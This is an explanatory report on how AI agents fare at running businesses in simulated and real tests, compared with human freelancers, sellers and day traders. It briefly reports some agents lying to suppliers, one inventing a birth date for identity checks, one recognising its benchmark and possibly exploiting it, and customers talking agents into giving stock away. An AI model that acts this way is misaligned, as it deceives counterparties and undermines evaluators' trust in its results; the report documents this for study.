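| Open after ten years | New US establishments in the information industry | 29% |
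| A profit in one year, before any pay for the owner | US sole proprietors | About 75% |
| A profit in one year, after wages | US small firms with employees | About half |
| More income for the owner than a job would pay | US owners of unincorporated businesses | Probably under half |

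## Which human earners are the fair comparison for an AI agent?

Many of the business owners in official statistics have staff, premises or savings. An AI agent that starts with a few hundred dollars and an internet connection is more like someone who looks for freelance work online, lists a first product on a marketplace or opens a trading account. Most people who try these things earn very little, and most day traders lose money. The odds look worse if the comparison includes everyone who signs up rather than only those who make a first sale.

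### Freelancers, sellers and app makers

Most people who register on freelance websites never get any work there. *How many online workers are there in the world?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) estimated that these sites had 163 million registered profiles. About 19 million of these freelancers had found work through the site, and about 5 million had completed ten projects or earned $1,000. That modest level was reached by about 3% of those who registered and about 26% of those who found a first job. The 3% figure is too pessimistic for someone who really tries, since some people probably registered without looking for work. But 26% is too optimistic for an agent with a new profile, because it has not yet found its first job.

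Small online tasks, such as labelling pictures, are easier to get. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara et al., 2018) recorded 2,676 people doing 3.8 million such tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. An agent that worked around the clock at $2 an hour would earn $48 a day. That would not cover the $133 a day that each agent in Bottleneck Labs' three-day test spent on computing, but it would easily cover the $2.22 that GPT-6 Astra spent per simulated day in Vending-Bench 2.

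People who sell goods online also tend to earn only a side income. Diana Farrell and Fiona Greig (2016), in *Paychecks, Paydays, and the Online Platform Economy*, studied payments into JPMorgan Chase customers' accounts. People who sold goods or rented out property through online platforms received an average of $314 in the months when they were active, before paying for stock and other expenses.

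Etsy's own figures suggest even less for a typical seller. For 2023, the company reported about $13.2 billion in sales and 9 million active sellers across its marketplaces. That averages roughly $1,470 per seller, and the typical seller presumably sold less.

App sales are even more concentrated. Rajiv Garg and Rahul Telang (2013), in *Inferring App Demand from Publicly Available Data*, estimated that the top paid iPhone app had 150 times as many downloads as the app ranked 200th. Most apps never get near the top 200. RevenueCat, which handles subscriptions for app makers, reported in 2024 that the median app among its customers earned less than $50 a month after a year. About 17% reached $1,000 a month. These figures cover only the company's own customers and leave out developers who never set up payments.

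In Bottleneck Labs' earlier test, an agent took over a live iPhone app for 24 hours, found no good way to reach new customers and earned nothing. If a subscription cost $5, an app making the typical $50 a month would get a payment about every three days, so most human app makers could also expect to earn nothing in a day.

### Day traders

Trading might suit an agent better than running a shop, because a trader needs no customers, reputation or stockroom. It also leaves unusually good records. *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) examined every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006. In an average year, about 450,000 people bought and sold the same stock on the same day at least once. Of these, 277,000 traded more than about $20,000 worth over the year, and about 20% of this smaller group beat the market after fees.

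Some of those winners were lucky. To find out how many were skilled, Barber and colleagues ranked traders by one year's results and then looked at their results the next year. Only about the top 4,000, less than 1% of all day traders, went on to profit reliably after costs. About 55,000 active traders made money in an average year, so roughly one winner in fourteen was in a group that could be expected to profit again.

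The top 500 traders went on to earn 0.379% a day after fees, assuming that they paid heavily discounted commissions. At that rate, an agent with $300 to trade would make about $1.14 a day, which would not cover a computing bill of either $2.22 or $133 a day. It would need less than $600 to cover the lower bill and about $35,000 to cover the higher one.

*Learning fast or slow*, a study of the Taiwanese market, found that day traders as a group lost money after fees in all 15 years it covered. Results from Taiwan's futures exchange were similar. CXO Advisory, which summarises investment research, reports that fewer than 20% of 3,470 people who day-traded there in 2007 and 2008 made a profit, and that the median trader lost about $940.

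Brazilian day traders did worse still. In *Day Trading for a Living?*, Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti (2020) followed everyone who began day trading in Brazil's stock-index futures between 2013 and 2015. Of those who kept going for more than 300 days, 97% lost money. The table combines the study's percentages with the number of starters from CXO Advisory's summary.

| Group | People | Share of all starters |
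|---|---|---|
| Started day trading | 19,646 | 100% |
| Continued for more than 300 trading days | 1,551 | 7.9% |
| Continued, and made a profit after fees | About 47 | 0.24% |
| Continued, and earned more than the minimum wage | About 17 | 0.09% |
| Continued, and earned more than a new bank teller | About 8 | 0.04% |

The last column is not quite a success rate, because some of the 18,095 people who stopped early may have been ahead when they stopped. The minimum wage and the bank teller's pay, which Chague and colleagues put at about $54 a day in an earlier version, are the wrong tests for an agent, because an agent only has to cover its own costs. The third row is the closest to that test.

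The most successful of these traders averaged $310 a day, but the daily results had a standard deviation of $2,560, so an ordinary bad day could lose several times a small agent's starting balance. CXO Advisory also notes that the study found no evidence that traders improved with practice.

General ability does not seem to help much either. *As pandemias de COVID-19 e de day trade no Brasil* (Chague and Giovannetti, 2025) found that 968,512 Brazilians who day-traded futures between March 2020 and the end of 2023 lost 9.9 billion reais before costs, or about 10,200 reais each. No occupation made money on average. Engineers lost an average of 12,500 reais and doctors 34,900, while building porters lost 2,700, probably because they had less to stake. Chague and Giovannetti attribute the losses to competition with financial institutions that have better technology, faster algorithms and more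 information. An AI agent would react faster than a human day trader, but it would compete with the same institutions, which can also use AI.

The results for Taiwan (20%) and Brazil (3%) differ partly because the markets differ and partly because the figures measure different things. The Taiwanese figure covers results over a single year, so luck can play a larger part, while the Brazilian figure covers only people who traded for more than 300 days. An agent that makes a profit over a month of trading has passed an easier test than either.

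### How an agent's position differs from a person's

No group of people matches an agent's circumstances exactly. Some of the differences make earning a living easier for the agent:

- An agent has no living costs, so it can keep a business that would be too small for a person.
- An agent can work at any hour. The 77 hours of Make Me a Million-Bench are nearly two full working weeks for a person. This advantage is smaller in practice than it sounds, since most of Bottleneck Labs' agents chose to spend the majority of their time asleep.
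- An operator can start many copies cheaply. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 95% of the time. Copies of one model probably make similar choices and similar mistakes, though, so their chances are unlikely to be independent.

Contracts and identity checks also make the comparison harder. A person can easily sign a contract and enter a date of birth to open a payment account, but an agent has no date of birth and cannot agree to a contract in its own name. In Make Me a Million-Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times, according to Faisal. Claude Fable 5.2 would not enter a false birth date, whereas Gemini 4 Neon made one up twice. An agent can therefore pass some identity checks by lying, but only until somebody verifies the answer.

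A new agent also has no reputation. *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick et al., 2006) measured how much this lowers the prices a seller gets. An established dealer sold matched sets of old postcards under both the usual name and new names with little history. Buyers paid the established name about 8% more. That difference is modest, but these buyers had already found the postcards and knew roughly what they were worth.

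For people who sell their labour, a first review can matter more. Amanda Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, hired 952 randomly chosen freelancers for data-entry jobs and then posted public evaluations of their work. Being hired once substantially improved their later chances of finding work, and a detailed evaluation helped further. A human beginner also starts without reviews, but can ask a friend or former employer for a first job. One of the Bottleneck Labs agents instead offered a software developer a free code review, and the developer recommended the service on social media in return.

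Websites can also block an agent. An agent using the Qwen 3.8 model reached its email provider's sending limit, then bought a subscription from another company and sent 113 more emails before that company temporarily blocked it. A person who sent the same messages would probably have been blocked too. Platforms do sometimes exclude users for being automated, but this block is only evidence that they exclude spammers.

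Finally, some customers treat an AI shopkeeper as a game. Anthropic reported that its employees goaded the agent running its office shop into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Few people would try this on the owner of a corner shop, who would refuse and remember them. Employees playing with a new agent may be more likely to exploit it than ordinary customers, but an anonymous online seller would also face professional fraudsters.

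An agent needs less income than a person but starts with fewer ways to earn it. Online beginners are a reasonable comparison for its chances of finding customers. If someone else has already supplied the accounts, premises and customers, established small businesses are a better comparison.

### How the tests have measured people

A more direct approach is to give a person the same task as the agent. For the original Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson had one participant play for five hours through a chat window, using the same tools as the models. The participant knew nothing about the simulation beyond the instructions, and turned the starting $500 into $844.05, counting unsold stock. Two of the nine models did better on average: Claude 3.5 Sonnet with $2,217.93 and o3-mini with $906.86.

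However, the participant's five hours covered only 67 simulated days, compared with roughly 124 for Sonnet's runs and 107 for o3-mini's, and the machine was still making sales when the time ended. The participant gained about $5.10 a day, more than o3-mini's $3.80 but less than Sonnet's $13.90.

One participant also can't show how much people vary. All the models had runs that went badly wrong, whereas the participant thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played. Backlund and Petersson found this plausible but acknowledged that they had only one human result. A participant who had run a shop might have earned several times as much, and a less careful one might have lost everything.

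Andon Labs calculated what a good player could earn in Vending-Bench 2, rather than having people play it. It took the most profitable product the models had found, family-size bags of Doritos, and assumed a good negotiator could get them at half price. It also assumed the player would spend the first 60 days learning what sold best. The result was $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 over the year.

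Epoch AI describes this figure as skilled-human performance, but the calculation doesn't depend on any skilled human having achieved it. Andon Labs meant the figure to show how much room the models had to improve. It considered its assumptions cautious, because real vending machines can sell much more valuable goods and people often talk its real machines into giving things away. Each assumption could still be too optimistic. For example, a person might find it hard to get half price from every supplier for ten months, particularly since the new version includes suppliers that try to cheat.

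The expert's calculated daily earnings are about 40 times what the real beginner made, even though both versions simulate customers in the same way. Astra's average of $15,515 on the Andon Labs leaderboard works out to a gain of about $41 a day, which is eight times the beginner's rate and a fifth of the expert's. Whether Astra is better than people at this business therefore depends almost entirely on which person it is compared with.

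Petersson has since given a more favourable view of agents in real shops. After a year of running the vending machine in Anthropic's office, he told Fortune (2026) that he didn't "actually think humans can do much better". He was speaking from experience, but a person would have to run the same machine for a while under the same conditions to confirm this.

Newer tests make this kind of comparison more pressing. *AutoVend* lists simulations of online stores, a supermarket and a cross-border shop, and notes that such tests mainly score agents by how much money they accumulate. Dollar scores can rank models, but $10,000 in a simulated supermarket means little unless we know what an ordinary shopkeeper would make there.

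### The 4% conversion rate

In Make Me a Million-Bench, all 12 sales came through Google Ads. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. The 4% figure is the only comparison with humans in his account of the results, and he does not give its source.

Average conversion rates depend on which businesses and actions they count. WordStream, an advertising software company, put the average for Google search advertisements at 3.75% in 2018, but only 2.81% for online shops. Such averages often count phone calls and completed forms as conversions, as well as purchases. They also come from businesses that are still paying for advertisements, and many of these businesses have had months to drop the advertisements that don't work, whereas Fable's were three days old.

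The difference is still too large to be just bad luck. Fable made 11 sales, so it must have had about 647 clicks. At 4%, those clicks would have produced about 26 sales, and a shortfall that large would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand. More likely explanations are weak offers, unconvincing websites, poorly chosen advertisements or no reputation. A person with a three-day-old shop could have had any of these problems.

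We can also use the conversion rate to estimate how much better a typical human business would have done with the same visitors. Fable took in $697.91, or about $63 a sale. Andon Labs reports that Fable's five businesses lost $1,013 in total, so they must have spent about $1,711. The table keeps that spending and the average price fixed and changes only the conversion rate.

| Share of clicks that led to a sale | Sales | Revenue | Result for all five businesses |
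|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, as Fable achieved | 11 | $698 | −$1,013 |
| 2.81%, WordStream's average for online shops | 18 | $1,154 | −$557 |
| 4%, the rate Faisal gives for people | 26 | $1,642 | −$69 |

Even at the human rate, the businesses would have lost a little money. The true loss would be larger, because fulfilling 15 more orders would cost money and a human owner would have spent days on the work.

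A measure based on revenue gives nearly the same answer. *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's* (von Hoffman, 2026) reports that a visit from a paid Google search brings in an average of $2.45. Fable earned about $1.08 a click. At $2.45, its visitors would have brought in about $1,585, and the five businesses would still have lost $126. Established advertisers also fail to make sales when they try something new. *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S* (Southern, 2026) reports that most advertisers made no sales from visits that came through ChatGPT ads.

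### What people might have earned with $1,000 and 77 hours

AI models founded all 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench, so it has no human score. The advertising figures suggest that competent people making similar offers would have come close to breaking even before any pay for their time. Two trials with people give some idea of how much the result could vary, although neither used the benchmark's rules.

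Tina Seelig, who teaches entrepreneurship at Stanford University, describes a class exercise in *What I Wish I Knew When I Was 20* (2009). She gave each of 14 student teams an envelope containing $5 and let them plan from Wednesday afternoon to Sunday evening. Once a team opened its envelope, it had two hours to earn as much as it could. The teams made about $200 on average, and several made more than $600.

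These students did far better than the agents with much less money, but mostly by using things the agents lacked. One team queued for tables at popular restaurants and sold its places to people who didn't want to wait. The most successful team sold its three minutes of presentation time in class to a company that wanted to recruit Stanford students. An agent can't stand in a queue, and the benchmark's ban on cold outreach would have stopped it from approaching a company uninvited. Stanford students in an entrepreneurship class also aren't typical founders.

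Suresh de Mel, David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff (2008) studied more ordinary businesses in *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises*. They gave grants of about $100 or $200 to randomly chosen owners of very small firms in Sri Lanka and compared their later profits with those of owners who got nothing. The extra capital earned about 5% a month, much more than bank interest rates. At that rate, $1,000 would earn about $5 in 77 hours, and these owners already had customers.

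A person starting from scratch would more likely have ended the 77 hours slightly below $1,000 than above it, unless they had a skill to sell and a ready buyer. Someone who left the money in the bank would have done better than every agent in the test, because all 15 businesses lost at least $18.

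## How well do AI agents run a business that people set up for them?

In Make Me a Million-Bench, agents had 77 hours to think of a business and find customers. In other tests, people hand the agent a business that is nearly ready to open. The best models now turn $500 into more than $15,000 in a year of running a simulated vending machine. The real vending business in Anthropic's offices lost money at first, but later avoided a loss in most weeks. Andon Labs' two larger ventures, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, were still losing money in autumn 2026.

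### A year with a simulated vending machine

An agent in Vending-Bench 2 starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine's location. If it did nothing, its money would last 250 days. The simulation ends early if an agent misses this payment for more than ten days in a row, so an idle agent would be out of business by about day 261. To last the whole year, an agent only has to make about $230.

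The agent searches the internet for wholesalers and orders goods from them by email. New emails appear in its inbox overnight. Deliveries go to a storeroom, and the agent uses a software tool to move the goods to the machine. The simulation calculates sales from the prices, the day of the week, the season and the weather. Card payments reach the agent's account within a day, but it has to collect cash from the machine.

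Andon Labs added difficulties it had met with its real machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, or make an attractive offer and then try to switch the goods. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers close, and unhappy customers demand refunds. To help the agents cope, Andon Labs also gave them better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. The September 2026 leaderboard covered 63 models, with GPT-6 Astra first and Claude Opus 5 second. Later that month, Andon Labs published results for three newer models, each based on six runs. The table also includes two November scores published by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

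| Model | Average balance after a year | Score from |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | September 2026 |
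| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | September 2026 |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. Gemini 4 Carbon beat Astra by $970, but Andon Labs gives a margin of error of $1,074 for Astra. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, and the margin of error for Opus 5 is $2,094. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is large enough that it is probably real.

If the best score kept rising by about $822 a month, it would take almost five more years to reach the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good player could make. Chinese models have trailed Western ones by about 111 days, but their best score has risen faster, by about $1,047 a month.

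Newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5, while the best final balance for a Grok model rose from $35, a loss of nearly all the starting money, to $10,537 with models released less than a year apart. According to Andon Labs, the most successful models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices from suppliers. Some also lie to suppliers to get those prices.

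Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, partly because it recognised the test. 新智元 reports that the model recalled the paper about the benchmark, including how the simulation sets demand for each product. It treated supplier closures and customer complaints as possible traps. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, and it haggled so weakly that it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought this caution explained only part of the low score. Even so, recognising the test could make a model do worse than it would in a real business, or better if it used what it knew about the simulation to its advantage.

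### The vending machines in Anthropic's offices

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same kind of business with real customers. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and answered messages from Anthropic's employees. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves. Andon Labs also received the agent's emails to wholesalers and supplied the goods itself, without telling the agent.

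Claudius was good at finding unusual products but bad at making money from them. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get it for free. It also offered employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a while, it told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

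The shop lost money, but Anthropic thought better instructions and tools could fix many of these mistakes.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. The machines had made more than $14,000 in sales to over 500 people, or less than $30 a person. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) says that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in.

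One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders. It agreed to sell one customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. By the agent's own estimate, it had promised goods that would cost about $493,000 and had taken in $40. It asked Andon Labs for advice and eventually cancelled the orders.

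The advice might have taken half an hour to give, which would add $12.50 to the agent's full cost at a market wage of $25 an hour. That is far less than the advice was worth to the business, since an agent with no one to ask would have had to break its promises or go bankrupt. Andon Labs also required a person to approve each purchase, which prevented a loss when customers copied an employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each.

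### How the office business improved

Anthropic reported in December 2025 that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared in the second phase of Project Vend. The business had expanded to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic combined the results from all locations, so profits at one machine may have offset losses at another.

Several things had changed at once. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It could browse the web to compare suppliers, see what it had paid for each item, and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. As a result, its prices were higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic considered such procedures among the most useful changes.

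Claudius also got a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Claudius then gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic suspected that the business became profitable despite the manager. A third agent, which designed clothing and other branded goods, was more useful, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

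Some of the improvement came from changes outside the agents. Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to profit from engraved tungsten cubes. With so many changes, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from better models.

The business still needed what Anthropic called "a great deal of human support". Staff delivered goods, stacked shelves and got the agents out of trouble. For example, Claudius and its manager were ready to agree on a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures. The business was self-funding only if its profit covered a wage for this help.

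Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test both versions of the system in their newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The agent's good results in the office therefore depended partly on customers who had stopped trying to cheat it.

Andon Labs soon moved on from the vending machine and put agents in charge of a shop and a café, Fortune reported in June 2026.

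### Andon Market in San Francisco

Andon Labs opened a shop in the Cow Hollow district in April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna got a corporate credit card, a budget of $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (SFist, 2026) and was still running on a Claude model in September.

Luna did much of the setup itself. It chose what to sell, haggled with suppliers, and ordered internet service, rubbish collection and a security system. An Andon Labs employee, Leah Stamm, was its main human contact during setup, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Luna also hired staff, but failed to schedule any of them for opening day.

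KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent, Luna, expected to make a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely. The shop lost about $13,000 in its first weeks. Luna estimated that the shop had to make about $500 a day to break even, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a Bloomberg report.

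The $500 estimate seems low if it refers to sales. The rent is $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day. The store lead, who bargained Luna up from $21 an hour to $24, would cost another $192 for an eight-hour day. That would leave $58 for stock and everything else. If the $500 instead refers to what remains after paying for the goods, a shop that sells goods at twice their cost would need $1,000 of sales a day.

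By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which would account for nearly all of the $40,000 drop. Since the shop also had to pay for staff and stock, Andon Labs was probably covering some costs separately, so the shop's loss may be larger than the fall in Luna's balance.

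The shop's main purpose may not be profit. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) saw no clear reason for it to exist except to market Andon Labs. Backlund gave a similar but kinder reason, saying he wanted to show people what would soon be possible. Either way, the company gets publicity that doesn't appear in the shop's accounts, and it can keep the shop open longer than an ordinary owner would.

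### Andon Café in Stockholm

The café also opened in April 2026, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs signed the lease and gave Mona a budget of about $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet service, got permits for outdoor seating, advertised for baristas, interviewed applicants, and hired two.

The café's first two weeks looked promising, with revenue of 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,659), according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). More than a quarter came from two deals that Mona negotiated. A customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, or $3.17 each, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The coffee deal brought in cash early, but the café still had to make the coffees.

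By the second week of May, the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000, Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Much of the spending went to one-time set-up costs, the Associated Press reported in the Durango Herald. Mona's first list of tasks included a $13,000 deposit, which would account for most of the spending if it came out of Mona's budget. A person opening a café might also spend far more than they earn in the first month.

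*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that seven months after opening, the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. Set-up costs can't explain these results. If nine customers spent $8 each, the café would take in $72, while one barista working eight hours at $15 an hour would cost $120. On these assumed figures, the café would lose money even if the model and the coffee beans were free.

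### What people supplied

All three ventures relied on people for things that an agent on its own would have to find or pay for.

| | Anthropic's vending machines | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Anthropic's offices | A shop leased by Andon Labs | A café leased by Andon Labs |
| Money and accounts | A starting balance and a payment system | $100,000, a company credit card and the necessary permits | About $21,000 and authority to deal with suppliers |
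| Customers | Anthropic's employees | Passers-by and people curious about the AI | Passers-by and people curious about the AI |
| Physical work | Andon Labs and Anthropic staff | Shop staff, whom Andon Labs legally employs | Baristas |
| Rescues | Staff approved purchases and stopped bad deals | Andon Labs sorted out pay for shifts that Luna cancelled | Baristas caught mistakes, and one came in on a day off to receive an emergency order |

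The help with customers mattered most. Anthropic's employees passed the machine every day, could ask for whatever they wanted, and found the agent entertaining. The shop and the café, by contrast, had to attract strangers. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name 13 days after the shop opened, acknowledged that novelty would bring people in only once.

The staff also did some of the managing. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that had a checklist. The clerk also called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off. Luna handled suppliers and deliveries, but a shop with an experienced clerk is a poor test of whether Luna could manage without one.

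### Why simulated profits are higher

The simulated business is much cheaper to run, since its location costs $2 a day and Andon Market's costs about $250. Gemini 4 Carbon, the best performer in Vending-Bench 2, gained an average of about $44 a day, which would cover only about a sixth of the shop's rent. An agent could therefore run the simulated machine very well and still be unable to keep a shop open in Cow Hollow.

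The simulation also supplies the customers, as Anthropic's offices did. Of the real ventures, only the office business has reported regular profits.

Real customers are also harder to deal with. Andon Labs found that people usually tried to trick each of its office agents several times a day. A persuasive customer can get an agent to give away everything it owns, which is worse than being overcharged by a simulated supplier.

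Some of the difference may come from the models, and a stronger one might run the same shop better. Claudius ran on models from 2025, and Luna started on one that wasn't among the ten best in the September leaderboard. One shop and one café are also very little evidence, and a person could easily have failed with either. Andon Labs has opened a waiting list for people who want to try Pion, the software that runs its real businesses. If many of them publish their accounts, it will be easier to tell whether a business did badly because of its agent or its location.

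### Which failures went away

The long breakdowns seen in early 2025 seem to have become less common in the strongest models. In the original Vending-Bench, agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into repetitive "meltdowns" from which they rarely recovered. The top models on the newer version of the benchmark show no loss of performance over the simulated year.

People fixed some other problems without a better model. In the summer of 2025, a manager agent declared a "nuclear payment" crisis because Andon Labs' staff had not answered it for about half an hour. Claudius and its manager also spent whole nights messaging each other about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually stopped these conversations with firmer instructions. Showing Claudius what it had paid for its stock made it less likely to sell at a loss.

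Forgetfulness has been a longer-lasting problem. Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees, and bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with only a few workers. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said Mona lost track of earlier orders once they dropped out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. This probably explains the duplicate orders, but not every lapse. In the original Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when agents broke down and when their context windows filled up.

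Luna had a similar problem with its own rules. In August 2026, it fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

The agents also still make mistakes about physical things that any employee could spot. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf for customers to see (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

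The café loses money mainly because it has too few customers to cover a barista's wages. With a better memory, the agent would have wasted less on gloves and napkins, but the café would still have lost money.

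## Can an AI agent start a business and make money unaided?

Three tests in 2026 suggest that AI agents can't yet start a business and make money unaided. In these tests, agents ran 23 real businesses without a person in charge, and none made a profit. All but one of the businesses started from nothing, so the agents had to find their own customers. They made 12 sales in total, all in Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench.

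### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In this test, three models each founded five businesses on Andon Labs' Pion software. Each business started with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting, a browser, email and a Stripe account for taking payments. The agent in charge had to think of something to sell, build a website, attract customers and deliver the orders, and it could start other agents to help.

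Besides the ban on cold outreach and the requirement for easy refunds, Faisal lists two more rules. The agents had to deliver within 24 hours, and they had to sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. The second rule excluded ordinary text written on request, which is the easiest product for a language model to make.

The businesses opened on 30 November 2026. In the table, spending is each model's revenue plus its total loss.

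| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Fable took in 41 cents for every dollar it spent, and Neon took in 9 cents.

Nearly all of Fable's revenue came from two businesses that sold paperwork people need in a hurry. Rescheck Desk, which sold builders the energy-code reports they need for a permit, brought in $316 from four sales. Same Day Funeral Programs brought in $338 from two sales. The other five sales, four from Santa Picked Up and one from Translated by Tomorrow, totaled about $44.

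Rescheck Desk came closest to breaking even. It spent about $450, or $112.50 for each $79 sale. Two more sales from the same spending would have left it $24 ahead, if the extra reports cost nothing to produce. According to Faisal, Andon Labs concluded that leading models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. Rescheck Desk is the best evidence that they are getting close, though the average business was much further from breaking even.

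### What the losses leave out

The losses exclude the cost of computing, which Andon Labs did not publish, according to Faisal. Each agent in Bottleneck Labs' three-day test cost $133 a day. At that rate, 77 hours would cost about $427 per business and $6,400 for all 15, more than twice the $2,742 that the businesses lost. GPT-6 Astra cost $2.22 a day in Vending-Bench 2, and at that rate the total would be only about $107. The true figure could be anywhere between the two totals, but it is probably nearer the higher one because these agents also had to build websites and find customers.

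Counting computing costs could change the ranking. Astra finished $114 per business ahead of Fable, so it would lose first place if its computing cost over $114 more per business than Fable's.

The accounts also leave out people's time. Faisal writes that Andon Labs allowed no human help, but also that Astra requested it 21 times and that Neon did tasks the other models sent to a person. Presumably the ban covered running the business, and someone was available for steps an agent couldn't or wouldn't take. If a person spent ten minutes on each of Astra's requests at $25 an hour, the help would cost $87.50 in total and raise Astra's average loss from $89 to $107.

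Neon lost the most money. It needed the least help, partly because it did things the others refused to do, such as making up a birth date.

### Why the model that sold nothing came first

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, and a model that spent nothing would have ranked first. Astra came closest to that, spending an average of $65 per business on advertising and about $24 on everything else. Faisal quotes Andon Labs' explanation that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

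The calculation was roughly right over 77 hours. If each dollar spent brings in 41 cents, as it did for Fable, the easiest way to lose less is to spend less. But Astra was not better at business, because if Fable had spent as much as Astra and still earned 41 cents on the dollar, it would have lost about $53 per business and come first.

Astra also had little evidence for its calculation, since an agent with no sales can't estimate what a typical customer is worth. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) attributes Astra's conclusion that doing nothing would pay best more to pessimism than to data.

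Some of Astra's caution only lost it money. It read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. Once an agent has paid for advertising, refusing an order loses the full price and saves very little.

Fable would have ranked first by revenue and Astra last, but an agent that has to support itself needs to make a profit. However, profit over three days mostly reflects how much an agent chose to spend.

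### What 77 hours can test

Three days is long enough to find out whether an agent can open a working shop and persuade a stranger to pay, which Fable did 11 times, but not whether the shop could last.

New businesses often lose money on advertising while they learn which adverts work. Suppose a business loses $300 this way in its first three days, but finds an advert that earns $20 a day more than it costs. It would recover the $300 in another 15 days and finish the year about $6,900 ahead, but Make Me a Million-Bench would record only the $300 loss.

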